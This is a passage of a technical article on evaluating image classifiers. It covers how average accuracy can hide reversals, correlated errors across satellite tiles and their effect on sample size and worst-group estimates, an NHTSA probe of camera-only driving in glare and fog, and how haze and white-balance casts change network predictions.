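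| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs from a new location | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Everyday objects from a new collection | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Sketches, for models trained on other styles | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

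Smaller subsets often had stronger reversals. With 50,000 chest X-rays, which is still 70% of the set, the correlation was −0.83.

Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images by the same outcome they then report, and a search through enough subsets will find a negative correlation even in pure noise. To guard against this, they split the models into three parts, using 60% to choose the images, 20% to settle the details of the search and the last 20% to calculate the correlations they report. A pattern that was only a coincidence in the errors of the first batch of models shouldn't reappear in new ones. The negative correlation did reappear, and on the chest X-rays it persisted, though weaker, when the new models came from entirely different families of network.

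Random subsets kept a positive correlation, usually a strong one. The images that models most often got wrong usually had a correlation near zero, so the selected images aren't simply the hardest ones. The images least similar to the training data, as measured with CLIP, often had positive correlations too.

But the held-out models were tested on the same images, so the result shows only that better models do worse on these particular images. To show the same for a context, someone would have to name the condition the images share, collect new images under that condition, and check whether better models do worse on those too.

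Lighting seems to be the context that distinguishes the selected wildlife photographs. They include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out include bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. It is less clear what distinguishes the selected X-rays. A category of problems with the lining of the lungs appears in 68% of them and 61% of the full set, a difference too small to define the subset. Salaudeen and colleagues also had language models describe how the selected images differed from the rest, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

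A few extreme models can turn an ordinary correlation negative. The rank correlations in the last column depend only on the order of the models, which is what matters for choosing one. For the sketches and for hospital 5, the rank correlation on the largest subset is positive. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers don't drive their results, which is convincing for the X-rays but not for these two subsets.

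Wrong labels could also produce a reversal. If an X-ray shows disease but is labelled disease-free, a model that is better at reading X-rays is more likely to be marked wrong. A result from Salaudeen and colleagues counts against this as the main explanation. They also tested models that match images with text, without training them on these datasets, and found positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected images. Wrong labels should have penalised the better models in this test too, at least if those models were any good at the task.

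A correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. Suppose a better model loses one point on 70% of the images and gains ten points on the other 30% (invented numbers). Its average accuracy rises by $0.3\times10-0.7\times1=2.3$ points. The correlation can therefore be reversed over most of a dataset even when the losses there are small, and the model with the higher average is usually still the better choice.

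On balance, choosing the images by outcome only slightly weakens the claim that averages can hide reversals, because that claim requires only that some reversals exist, and the held-out models support it. The choice does more to weaken the claim that spurious correlations cause them, because the only evidence for that is a few suggestive descriptions.

### When the average is the right measure

None of this makes average accuracy a bad measure. If the images in use come from the same distribution as the test images, and every error costs the same, then the expected cost of using a model is proportional to its error rate. The model with the highest average accuracy is then simply the best one. In the example with 10,000 images, someone who chose B over A out of concern for the tinted images would get 44 more wrong answers. If those answers go into a total, such as the area of farmland in a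 country, it may not matter much which images they came from. (It would matter if the errors all pushed the total in the same direction.)

Worst-group accuracy can also lead to poor choices, because it ignores how common each group is. A model C that is right on 91% of both tinted and ordinary images would beat B on worst-group accuracy, 91% to 90%, but it would make 900 errors where B makes 321.

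Koh and colleagues choose the measure to suit the purpose. When a model has to work in places it never trained on, they usually aim for low average error. When the groups are known but their shares of the data may change, they usually measure performance on the worst group. For product reviews, where the test set has over a thousand reviewers, they use the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, which is less sensitive to one unusual person than the minimum.

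The case for choosing a model by average accuracy therefore relies on all errors being equally serious and each context's share of the images staying the same. If an error on a tinted image is $k$ times as serious as one on an ordinary image, the weighted error total is $97+180k$ for model A and $291+30k$ for model B. B becomes the better choice once $k$ exceeds about 1.3, so even a modest difference in seriousness is enough to change the decision.

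Hardly anyone who uses a land-use classifier has images mixed in the same proportions as EuroSAT. A person mapping one valley during a hazy week might have 40% tinted images, or none. If researchers publish the accuracies on tinted and untinted images alongside the average, each user can calculate the average for their own mix. Someone who expects 10% of their images to be tinted would get an average accuracy of 93.1% for A and 96.3% for B.

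## What changes when the failures come together?

Model A, the invented classifier that is wrong on 1% of ordinary images and 60% of tinted ones, misclassifies 2.77% of all images when 3% are tinted. This error rate is the same whether the tinted images are scattered or side by side. In satellite data they are usually side by side, because researchers cut one large picture, called a scene, into many small images, called tiles, and haze can cover most of a scene at once. Errors that occur together because the images share a context are called correlated failures. They affect what the classifier is good for and how far people can trust its test score.

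### The same error rate, scattered or together

Suppose each scene has 100 tiles, and a tint covers every tile in 3% of the scenes and no tiles in the rest. (Real haze is patchier.) We can compare model A with a classifier that makes as many errors but scatters them, so that every tile has a 2.77% chance of being wrong, whether or not its neighbours are wrong.

| | Errors scattered | Errors together (model A) |
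| --- | --- | --- |
| Average errors per scene | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| Scenes with no errors | 6% | 36% |
| Scenes with at least 10 errors | 0.05% | 3% |
| Scenes with at least half the tiles wrong | Fewer than 1 in $10^{49}$ | 2.95% |

Model A gets more scenes entirely right than the scattered classifier does, but it also ruins nearly 3% of scenes. In practice, scattered errors would never ruin a scene.

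A user can often repair scattered errors with a simple program, such as one that replaces a lone "river" tile in the middle of a forest with the label of the tiles around it. In a tinted scene, most of the surrounding tiles may be wrong too, so the same program can replace correct labels with wrong ones. Scattered errors also do less harm to local results, because they leave every valley on the map slightly wrong, whereas model A gets most valleys right and a few almost completely wrong.

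Correlated failures have one advantage over scattered ones, which is that they can be set aside together. Someone who can recognise the tinted scenes can remove 65% of the errors by excluding 3% of the data.

### Why a majority vote fails

Voting is a common way to get a reliable answer from unreliable parts. Suppose a scene is all land, and the classifier labels each of its 100 tiles as land or water. The majority label becomes the answer for the whole scene.

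When errors are scattered, the majority vote of a hundred tiles is practically never wrong. With model A, the vote is also practically never wrong on an ordinary scene, but on a tinted one each tile is more likely to be wrong than right, so the majority is wrong 97% of the time. Over all scenes, the vote is wrong on 2.92%, which is slightly worse than the 2.77% error rate of a single tile.

Voting amplifies whichever answer is more common within the scene. If model A were wrong on 40% of tinted tiles instead of 60%, the vote would be right on about 98% of tinted scenes. So a modest improvement on tinted tiles can make the vote much more accurate, provided it moves the error rate below one half.

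With ten labels, the correct one can win with only 40% of the votes if the wrong votes are spread over the other nine. A tint that made dry land look like water would probably concentrate the wrong votes on "river" or "sea or lake", and the correct label would lose.

### How many independent tiles is a test set worth?

A classifier that gets one tile of a hazy scene wrong tends to get the others wrong too, so testing a second tile from that scene reveals less than testing a tile from another scene. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and they handle it with a quantity called the design effect.

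Score each tile 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of that score, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores of two tiles from the same scene. The variance of the total over $m$ tiles has $m$ terms of $\sigma^2$, one for each tile, and $m(m-1)$ terms of $\rho\sigma^2$, one for each ordered pair of different tiles:

$$\text{Var}(\text{errors in a scene})=m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

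Independent errors would give $m\sigma^2$. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of tiles by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent tiles that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For model A, the chance that two tiles from the same scene are both wrong is $0.97\times0.01^2+0.03\times0.6^2=1.09\%$. If the errors were independent it would be $0.0277^2$, or 0.08%. The correlation is the difference between these, divided by the variance:

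$$\rho=\frac{0.01090-0.00077}{0.0277\times0.9723}\approx0.38$$

In a test set of 10,000 tiles from 100 scenes, the design effect is about 38, so the tiles estimate accuracy about as precisely as 260 independent ones would. The usual formula for the standard error, which assumes independence, gives 0.16 percentage points, but the correct figure is about 1.0. A report of "97.2%, plus or minus 0.3" should therefore have been "97.2%, plus or minus 2", and a lead of half a point over another model could easily be due to which scenes happened to be in the test.

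Collecting more tiles from the same scenes hardly helps:

| Scenes | Tiles from each | Total tiles | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | About 230 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | About 260 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | About 2,280 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

100 scenes can never provide more information than $100/\rho$, or about 266, independent tiles, however many tiles each scene supplies. A budget for labelling 10,000 tiles is therefore best spread over as many scenes as possible.

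In practice nobody knows $\rho$ in advance. But an evaluator who knows which scene each tile came from can calculate the accuracy for each scene and see how much it varies, or resample whole scenes at random and recalculate the average each time. Both methods allow for correlation even when its cause is unknown, but they can only measure variation among scenes in the test set.

That is a serious limitation when the context is rare. If 3% of scenes are tinted and a test set has 20 scenes, the chance that none of them is tinted is $0.97^{20}$, or 54%. Even with 2,000 tiles, the test would more likely than not put model A's accuracy at about 99% without revealing the failure. A test set needs 99 scenes to have a 95% chance of including at least one tinted scene, however many tiles it contains.

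### Splitting by tile or by scene

A random split by tile can put parts of the same hazy scene in both the training set and the test set. Splitting by scene keeps all of a scene's tiles in the same set.

*Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) takes the equivalent precaution with photographs. It contains many versions of each photograph, repainted by a program in different visual styles, and keeps all versions of one photograph on the same side of the split. Otherwise a model could score well by recognising the photograph.

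A crop-mapping network can score lower on images from elsewhere. In *A Modelling and Evaluation Framework for EuroCrops-Driven Sentinel-2 Crop Segmentation*, Scarlat, Plajer and Băicoianu (2026) cut 67,337 patches from Sentinel-2 images of five European countries by sliding a fixed window across them, and trained a network to label the crop in every pixel. On test patches from the same collection, it labelled 86.9% of pixels correctly and its mean intersection over union was 0.77. (This measure divides the area where the predicted and true crop maps agree by the area that either one covers, and averages over crops.) Its scores dropped clearly on Belgian fields and two other collections. Maize and wheat transferred better than several rarer crops.

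This is only indirect evidence about splitting. Some of the external collections also define crops differently or use another annotation procedure, so part of the drop would have occurred even with a perfect split.

Splitting by tile can be suitable when the classifier will fill gaps in a map of scenes that already have some labels, because the new tiles will resemble the training tiles, including any haze. Splitting by scene is a better test for a classifier that will label next month's pictures. But it also makes the result from a single test set depend more on chance, since with few scenes the tinted ones may all end up in the training set. The usual remedy is to divide the scenes into, say, five parts and train five times, holding out a different part for testing each time, so that every scene is tested exactly once. If the collection contains only one tinted scene, though, this still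 gives only one observation of how the classifier handles tint.

### What 63 images can tell us

Suppose the classifier gets 19 of 63 tinted test images wrong. The 19 is invented, but 63 is the number of tinted test images that Risser and colleagues had for rivers and highways. The error rate is 30%, and a standard 95% interval for it, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

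with $\hat p=19/63$, $n=63$ and $z=1.96$. It runs from 20% to 42%. For comparison, 59 errors among the 1,187 untinted test images would give an interval from 3.9% to 6.4%. The two intervals are far apart, so 63 images would be plenty to show that the tinted group is worse. They would be far too few to tell a model with 25% error on it from one with 35%. (Testing the same images with and without a tint, which is called a paired test, can detect much smaller effects.)

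Even the wide interval may be too narrow, because the formula assumes that the 63 images are independent. If they came from seven scenes with nine tiles each, and the errors within a scene had a correlation of 0.2 (more invented numbers), the design effect would be 2.6. The 63 images would then give only as much information as about 24 independent ones, and the interval would run from 16% to 50%.

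### Why the lowest of many groups looks too low

Worst-group accuracy is also biased downward when there are many small groups. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 90% on every group, and each group has 20 test images. Some groups will score 95% by luck and some 80%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these scores, so it averages 83% with 4 groups and 69% with 144, although no group is truly worse than any other. Larger groups reduce the bias, but with 144 groups of 200 images the average is still about 84%.

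The minimum score is also too low on average when the groups do differ. Each group's score is right on average, but the minimum can't be higher than the score of the truly worst group, and sometimes another group scores even lower by chance.

Mussard and colleagues observed this by increasing the number of groups in a controlled way. They combined $K$ kinds of subject with $K$ styles to make $K^2$ groups, up to 144 groups at $K=12$. In the training data, each kind of subject appeared mostly in one style and rarely in the others. On several datasets, worst-group accuracy approached zero as $K$ grew, while accuracy over all the groups remained relatively high.

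Statistical bias can't be the whole explanation for such low scores, because having more combinations also raises the chance that one of them really is hard or has poor images. A second experiment separates the two explanations better. The researchers discarded images from the larger groups until all groups were the same size, trained models on the remaining images, and used a validation set to choose the training settings. With $K$ of 4 or more, choosing settings by the mean accuracy of the three worst groups gave better worst-group accuracy on the test set than choosing by worst-group accuracy itself. With $K=8$, even choosing by average accuracy did slightly better. If worst-group accuracy on the validation set were a reliable guide, choosing by it should have given the best result. These results come from 50 runs for each setting on a dataset of textures.

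The mean accuracy of the worst three groups is steadier than the minimum because chance error in any one group counts for only a third of it. It is still biased low, averaging 72% in the example with 144 equal groups of 20, compared with 69% for the single worst group and a true accuracy of 90%. It is better than the minimum for choosing settings, but it is a poor estimate of the worst group's accuracy.

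Wildlife cameras raise the same difficulty, with each camera's location as a group, because habitats and common species differ from place to place. Jiang and colleagues summarise results on one such collection, iWildCam, by overall accuracy and by group-averaged accuracy. Averaging over groups avoids the downward bias of the minimum, but one failing location among a hundred barely changes the average, and worst-group accuracy was meant to reveal such failures.

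A cleaner way to estimate the worst group's accuracy is to split the test images into two halves that share no scenes, find the lowest-scoring group on one half, and calculate that group's accuracy on the other. This may pick the wrong group, but the accuracy it gives for that group is unbiased because luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second.

Pooling is another option. The simplest kind merges groups that share a context, so that all tinted images count as one group whatever their label. That gives larger numbers but could hide a failure confined to tinted highways. Partial pooling keeps the groups separate and pulls each one's accuracy towards the average:

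$$\tilde a_g=\frac{n_g\,a_g+k\,\bar a}{n_g+k}\qquad\qquad k=\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of test images in the group, $a_g$ is its measured accuracy and $\bar a$ is the overall accuracy. The constant $k$ has the same effect as adding $k$ images with average accuracy to the group. Its formula comes from a standard model of how groups vary, in which $\rho$ is the correlation between errors within a group. For example, a classifier might get 12 of a group's 20 images right and have an overall accuracy of 97.2%. If the groups differ as sharply as model A's scenes do, with $\rho=0.38$, then $k$ is about 1.7 and the estimate rises only from 60% to 63%. If $\rho$ is 0.02 and the groups are nearly alike, $k$ is 49 and the estimate rises to 86%.

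Partial pooling is sensible for a list of a hundred locations. It's riskier when one group is truly exceptional and the rest are alike, because the similarity of the others makes $\rho$ small, and the formula treats the exceptional group's poor result as chance.

### Does a second model help?

One possible check is to run a second classifier and have a person look at every image on which the two disagree. This catches an error only if the second classifier doesn't make the same one.

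Suppose the second model has the same error rates as model A and, within each context, makes its errors independently of model A's. The two models are then wrong together on 1.09% of images. Multiplying their overall error rates would predict 0.08%, which is fourteen times too low. The gap arises only because both models make more errors on tinted images.

Adding a third such model and taking a majority vote raises the error rate on tinted images from 60% to 65%, for the same reason as in the vote over tiles. Average accuracy hides this because the overall error rate falls from 2.8% to 2.0%.

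How real models compare is a question of measurement. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from their accuracies alone if their errors were independent. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors on exactly the same images. For model A and its twin it is 0.38, the same as $\rho$, because in both cases the correlation comes entirely from the shared context. Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks were remarkably consistent with one another, whatever their architecture, but only slightly more consistent with people than chance would predict.

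Those networks had mostly learned in similar ways from similar data. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021), Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk found that errors became less correlated as training methods diverged. Two models with about 76.5% accuracy each on ImageNet reached 83.4% together. So a second model can help a good deal, but changing only the architecture may not make its errors different enough.

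The chest X-ray results from Salaudeen and colleagues are a warning here, because better models did worse across different families of network. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Answering questions is very different from classifying hazy images, but these results are evidence against assuming that models' errors become less alike as the models improve.

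How much a second model helps with tinted images depends on how well it classifies them. Model B, which is wrong on only 10% of them, shares 7.5% of model A's errors, whereas model A's twin shares 39%. Overall error consistency is at best a rough guide to this, because tinted images are as small a part of it as they are of average accuracy. Measuring how often the two models fail together on tinted images would be better. A different kind of sensor could help more than either of these second models, if haze doesn't affect it.

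### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating a possible case of correlated failure in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises, and that relies entirely on cameras for its view of the road. FSD does much more than classify images, but glare, fog and dust are contexts in the same sense as haze over a satellite scene, because they change how the car ahead looks while it remains a car.

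Glare can also last for many seconds and affect every picture the camera takes in that time. A system that missed a car in 1% of pictures at random would find it a fraction of a second later. If glare causes the miss, the next picture probably has the same glare.

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and it added software meant to detect when the cameras could no longer see well and warn the driver. That software is the subject of an NHTSA inquiry. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary stage on 18 March 2026, lists nine relevant crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine.

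The warning software is a second check, and it presumably relies on the same cameras as the driving software. The driver is a third check, but low sun can dazzle a person too. In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA notes that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone.

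Nine crashes aren't enough to establish a failure rate. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of crashes, and nobody has published how many miles the system drove in fog or glare. The mileage requested in the July letter is broken down by month, driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility.

It also asks Tesla whether some of its public statements are accurate. In one, Tesla argued that because its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, FSD can react safely to any strange situation, however rare. But as with tiles, a vast number of miles in clear weather reveals little about fog, and a thousand cars in the same fog bank are closer to one observation than to a thousand.

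Other questions in the letter are much closer to what a tester would want to know. NHTSA asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects, with separate figures for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. For two versions of the warning software, it asks how many training, validation and test examples show fog, glare or airborne dust, and how many correct warnings, false alarms and misses there were.

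NHTSA's inquiry is now an engineering analysis, which KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and NHTSA planned to examine six more incidents. As of August 2026, the agency had not announced a finding. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions. Answers about performance in each condition and the make-up of the datasets were still due on the original date, 12 August.

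## Why does a colour cast change a classifier's answer?

A colour cast changes every pixel value that a classifier receives. The cast can come from the air between the ground and the camera, or from the software that turns the camera's measurements into a picture. Whether it changes the predicted label depends on how heavily the classifier relies on colour.

### From the ground to the satellite

Sunlight travels down through the air, reflects off the ground and travels up through the air again to the satellite. Some of it takes a short cut, because the air scatters it into the camera before it touches the ground. For each spectral band, the result is roughly

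$$\rho_{\text{top}}\approx\rho_{\text{air}}+T\,\rho_{\text{ground}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{ground}}$ is the reflectance of the surface, meaning the share of incoming light that it reflects. $T$ is the share of light that survives both trips through the air, and $\rho_{\text{air}}$ is the air's own contribution. (The formula leaves out light that bounces between ground and air more than once.)

Air molecules scatter light in inverse proportion to the fourth power of its wavelength. Sentinel-2 measures blue at 490 nanometres and red at about 665, so clean air scatters the blue light $(665/490)^4$, or about 3.4, times as strongly as the red. Haze particles also scatter light, while water vapour and ozone absorb some of it. *An Atmospheric Correction Integrated LULC Segmentation Model for High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (2024) argues that land-cover networks need images with these effects removed.

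Haze alters dark surfaces the most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it adds 0.04 to the reflectance in the blue band and lets through 85% of the light from the ground. Dark water with a true reflectance of 0.03 would then measure 0.066, more than twice its true value. A bright roof with a reflectance of 0.40 would measure 0.38. This haze would brighten any surface with a reflectance below about 0.27. Most natural land is well below that in blue, so nearly all of a rural scene would look brighter in the blue band.

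A low sun yellows the light that reaches the ground, but the air also adds relatively more blue light to an image taken from orbit. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, its light crosses twice as much air as when it is overhead, and the blue light added by the air roughly doubles relative to the light falling on each square metre of ground. So in a winter image, a dark surface can look bluer even though the sunlight on it is yellower.

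### Correcting for the air

Sentinel-2 images come at two processing levels. Level-1C gives top-of-atmosphere reflectance, $\rho_{\text{top}}$ in the formula, and Level-2A gives an estimate of surface reflectance, $\rho_{\text{ground}}$. *Semi-supervised learning for marine anomaly detection on board satellites* (2025) describes these reflectances as what an instrument would measure just above the atmosphere and just above the land, respectively. EuroSAT's multispectral version uses uncorrected Level-1C images (Benfenati, Rinaldi and Tommasino, *EarthJev*, 2026).

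To convert one level to the other, a program called Sen2Cor has to estimate $T$ and $\rho_{\text{air}}$, which depend on the amount of haze. In one of its modes, it takes that amount from a European atmospheric monitoring service. *An uncertainty-aware Bayesian framework for machine learning classification models* (2025) varied the amount over 25 runs of Sen2Cor, producing 25 corrected versions of the same image. Surface reflectance is therefore an estimate, and an error in the haze estimate can leave part of a cast in place or add the opposite one. Correction is especially difficult over water because water reflects little light. *Chlorophyll-a Mapping and Prediction in the Mar Menor Lagoon* (2025) describes the standard correction as inadequate there and uses neural networks designed for water.

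Correction made little difference in one direct comparison. *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026) fine-tuned the same network separately on corrected and uncorrected versions of the same scenes. It measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (recall is the share of real buildings that the network finds). The median F1 was 0.535 with correction and 0.525 without, and in six months of the year the uncorrected images did as well or slightly better. However, each network was tested on the same kind of image it was trained on, and a median barely reflects performance on rare hazy scenes.

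### From measurements to a picture

Software can magnify a small colour cast when it turns satellite measurements into a viewable picture. Measurements of land usually fill only a small part of the possible range, so the software stretches that part over the whole brightness scale. Benfenati and colleagues, for example, map the 2nd percentile of each colour band in their training images to 0 and the 98th to 1.

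Suppose those two percentiles are 0.02 and 0.15 in the blue band (invented values). Haze that adds 0.03 to the reflectance then raises the pixel value by $0.03/0.13$, or 23% of full scale, which is 59 units out of 255. This could be why EuroSAT's blue veil is especially noticeable in the visible pictures.

A fixed stretch applies the same limits to every image, so it preserves a tint. Some software instead calculates new limits for each picture and each band. This removes much of an even haze but can distort true colours. In a picture filled by a lake, it would stretch tiny differences in the water over the whole scale, and the lake might not look blue.

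### A grey road under a blue tint

The next example uses single pixels and a deliberately simple classifier. The river's values, with and without a tint, come from the first example of a river under two tints. The road is grey, and it gets the same tint: 5 units of red, 10 of green and 30 of blue. The classifier calculates

$$\text{score}=k\,(\text{blue}-\text{red})-\text{brightness}$$

where brightness is the average of the three values, and it answers "river" if the score is positive and "highway" otherwise. The constant $k$ sets how much colour counts. All the values are invented.

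| Pixel | Red, green, blue | Blue minus red | Brightness | Score, $k=2$ | Score, $k=4$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| River | 20, 30, 45 | 25 | 32 | 18 | 68 |
| River, tinted | 25, 40, 75 | 50 | 47 | 53 | 153 |
| Road | 60, 60, 60 | 0 | 60 | −60 | −60 |
| Road, tinted | 65, 70, 90 | 25 | 75 | −25 | 25 |

Either value of $k$ gives the right label for both untinted pixels, so untinted training images provide no reason to prefer one over the other. The tint raises the road's blue-minus-red value from 0 to 25, which is the untinted river's value. With $k=2$ the road is still bright enough to count as a highway, but with any $k$ above 3 the classifier labels it a river.

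The tint only raises the river score, so a network that worked like this would make its extra errors by mistaking highways for rivers. Real networks also use shape and surroundings, which can help them recognise the road despite the tint, but a road three pixels wide has little visible shape.

### How the tint travels through a network

Before an image enters a network, software usually normalises it by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. Both values come from training images and are the same for every image, so normalising doesn't remove a tint. With the constants that most people use for ImageNet, the standard deviation for blue is 0.225 of the full scale, so a tint of 30 units out of 255 shifts the blue channel by about half a standard deviation at every pixel. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that different constants made CLIP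 models more robust to noise, but that result doesn't extend to tints.

In a convolutional network, each filter in the first layer then multiplies a small patch of pixels by a set of weights and adds up the results. If a tint adds $\delta_c$ to every pixel in channel $c$, the filter's output becomes

$$\sum_{i,c}w_{i,c}\,(x_{i,c}+\delta_c)=\sum_{i,c}w_{i,c}\,x_{i,c}+\sum_c\delta_c\sum_i w_{i,c}$$

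where $x_{i,c}$ is the value of pixel $i$ in channel $c$ and $w_{i,c}$ is its weight. The last term is the effect of the tint. It vanishes if the weights for each channel add up to zero, as they do in a pure edge detector, which subtracts one side of the patch from the other. A filter that compares blue with red has positive weights in one channel and negative weights in the other, so the tint changes its output.

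Trained networks have many colour-sensitive filters. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, review earlier work that found strongly colour-selective units in every layer. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, rotated the hue of an image step by step and found that the responses of many first-layer channels in ResNet-34, a 34-layer relative of ResNet18, changed substantially with the hue.

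Many networks, including ResNets, average their final features over the whole image. If noise gave each pixel of a 64 by 64 image an independent error, averaging all 4,096 pixels would shrink the error by a factor of 64. A tint pushes every pixel the same way, so averaging doesn't shrink its effect. The network also sets negative values to zero between layers, and a uniform shift can move a feature from zero to positive over most of the image.

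### White balance in ordinary photographs

Ordinary cameras have a similar problem. White paper under a yellowish lamp reflects yellowish light, so the camera uses white balance, which estimates the colour of the lamp and rescales red, green and blue to make the paper look white. If the camera assumes a yellowish lamp when the photograph was taken in daylight, it boosts the blue and gives the whole picture a blue cast.

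People tend to throw such photographs away, so collections from the web contain few of them, according to Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* To measure the effect, they made ten variants of each colour image in ImageNet's validation set, using five colour temperatures (from the 2,850 kelvin of a warm lamp to a bluish 7,500) and two styles of camera processing. That gave 491,010 images. Six networks trained on the original ImageNet all lost a similar amount of accuracy:

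| Network | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| AlexNet | −11.2 |
| VGG-16 | −10.4 |
| VGG-19 | −10.2 |
| GoogLeNet | −10.7 |
| ResNet-50 | −11.1 |
| ResNet-101 | −10.9 |

These networks are now outdated, but the comparison is still useful because the newer and deeper ones lost almost as much accuracy as AlexNet, which dates from 2012. One of the five colour temperatures is usually close to the correct one, so the average drop includes some images with hardly any cast, and the strongest casts presumably lowered accuracy more than the table shows. Two networks for semantic segmentation, which label every pixel, lost only 2.4 and 2.6 points of pixel accuracy on another dataset.

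The variants were synthetic. Afifi and Brown started with 1,797 photographs that had correct and incorrect renderings, and fitted a formula for the colour change between each pair. For a new image, their program finds the 25 photographs with the most similar colours and blends those photographs' formulas.

They then compared remedies on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of everyday objects. Testing on synthetic casts would have favoured any network that had trained on casts from the same program. So they also collected 518 unprocessed camera files and rendered them with standard photo software, which produced 15,098 test images with realistic errors. AlexNet's accuracy on these was:

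| Training images | Good white balance | Wrong white balance | Wrong, then corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 79.2% | 73.4% | 77.2% |
| Corrected | 78.4% | 75.7% | 78.4% |
| With hue, saturation and value jitter | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| With red, green and blue jitter | 79.1% | 77.9% | 78.3% |
| With realistic casts | 79.9% | 78.8% | 78.7% |

Correcting the test images recovered 3.8 of the 5.8 points the original network had lost. Training on realistic casts recovered 5.4 points without correcting the test images, and accuracy on good photographs didn't fall.

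Jittering red, green and blue recovered 4.5 points, so most of the benefit came from simply varying the colours. The remaining 0.9-point advantage of realistic casts is less certain, because the 15,098 images come from only 518 photographs. Errors on different renderings of one photograph are surely correlated, so the effective sample size is far below 15,098.

More recent work has also tried correcting the image. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents FoCal, a program that tries different colour changes on an incoming image and keeps the version that scores as most typical under two large pretrained models. It raised CLIP's accuracy on colour-shifted images by 9.9 points on average, and by nearly 15 for larger shifts, without retraining. Colour shifts had therefore lowered CLIP's accuracy substantially, even though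 it was trained on far more images than the networks of 2019. FoCal needs many trial versions of each image and didn't surpass methods built specially for colour correction.

Any method that estimates a colour cast from the image alone can confuse the cast with the scene's own colours. The classic grey-world method, for example, rescales the colour channels until the image's average colour is grey. On a satellite image of only a lake, it would remove the blue that identifies the water.

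### Why ordinary colour jitter is a poor imitation

Colour jitter means randomly changing the colours of training images. Afifi and Brown tested two common kinds. One adds a random amount to each of the red, green and blue channels. The other shifts the hue by a random amount and multiplies the saturation and value.

Shifting an image's hue or multiplying its saturation leaves grey pixels grey, because their saturation is zero. A real cast, however, turns grey surfaces blue or orange. A network could therefore train on thousands of hue-jittered road images without ever encountering a grey road turned blue, which was the difficulty in the example above.

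Random colour jitter often produces unrealistic colours. Lamps and daylight vary mainly between orange and blue, so white-balance errors do too, but jitter also produces green skin and purple grass. Training a network to handle purple grass may make it ignore useful colour evidence for the sake of a situation that hardly ever arises.

Cameras also apply white balance before other steps that change contrast and colour nonlinearly. A white-balance error therefore shifts dark, medium and bright pixels by different amounts in the final image, and no single addition or multiplication per channel can reproduce that. Afifi and Brown's formulas include squares and products of the channels for this reason.

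Haze is simpler to imitate, at least when a fixed linear stretch produces the picture. Within each channel, the air adds roughly the same amount to every pixel, so adding a constant to blue, and smaller constants to green and red, should work fairly well. But random shifts chosen independently for each channel rarely have those proportions, and if they average zero, half of them subtract where haze would add.

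### The same roofs from two providers

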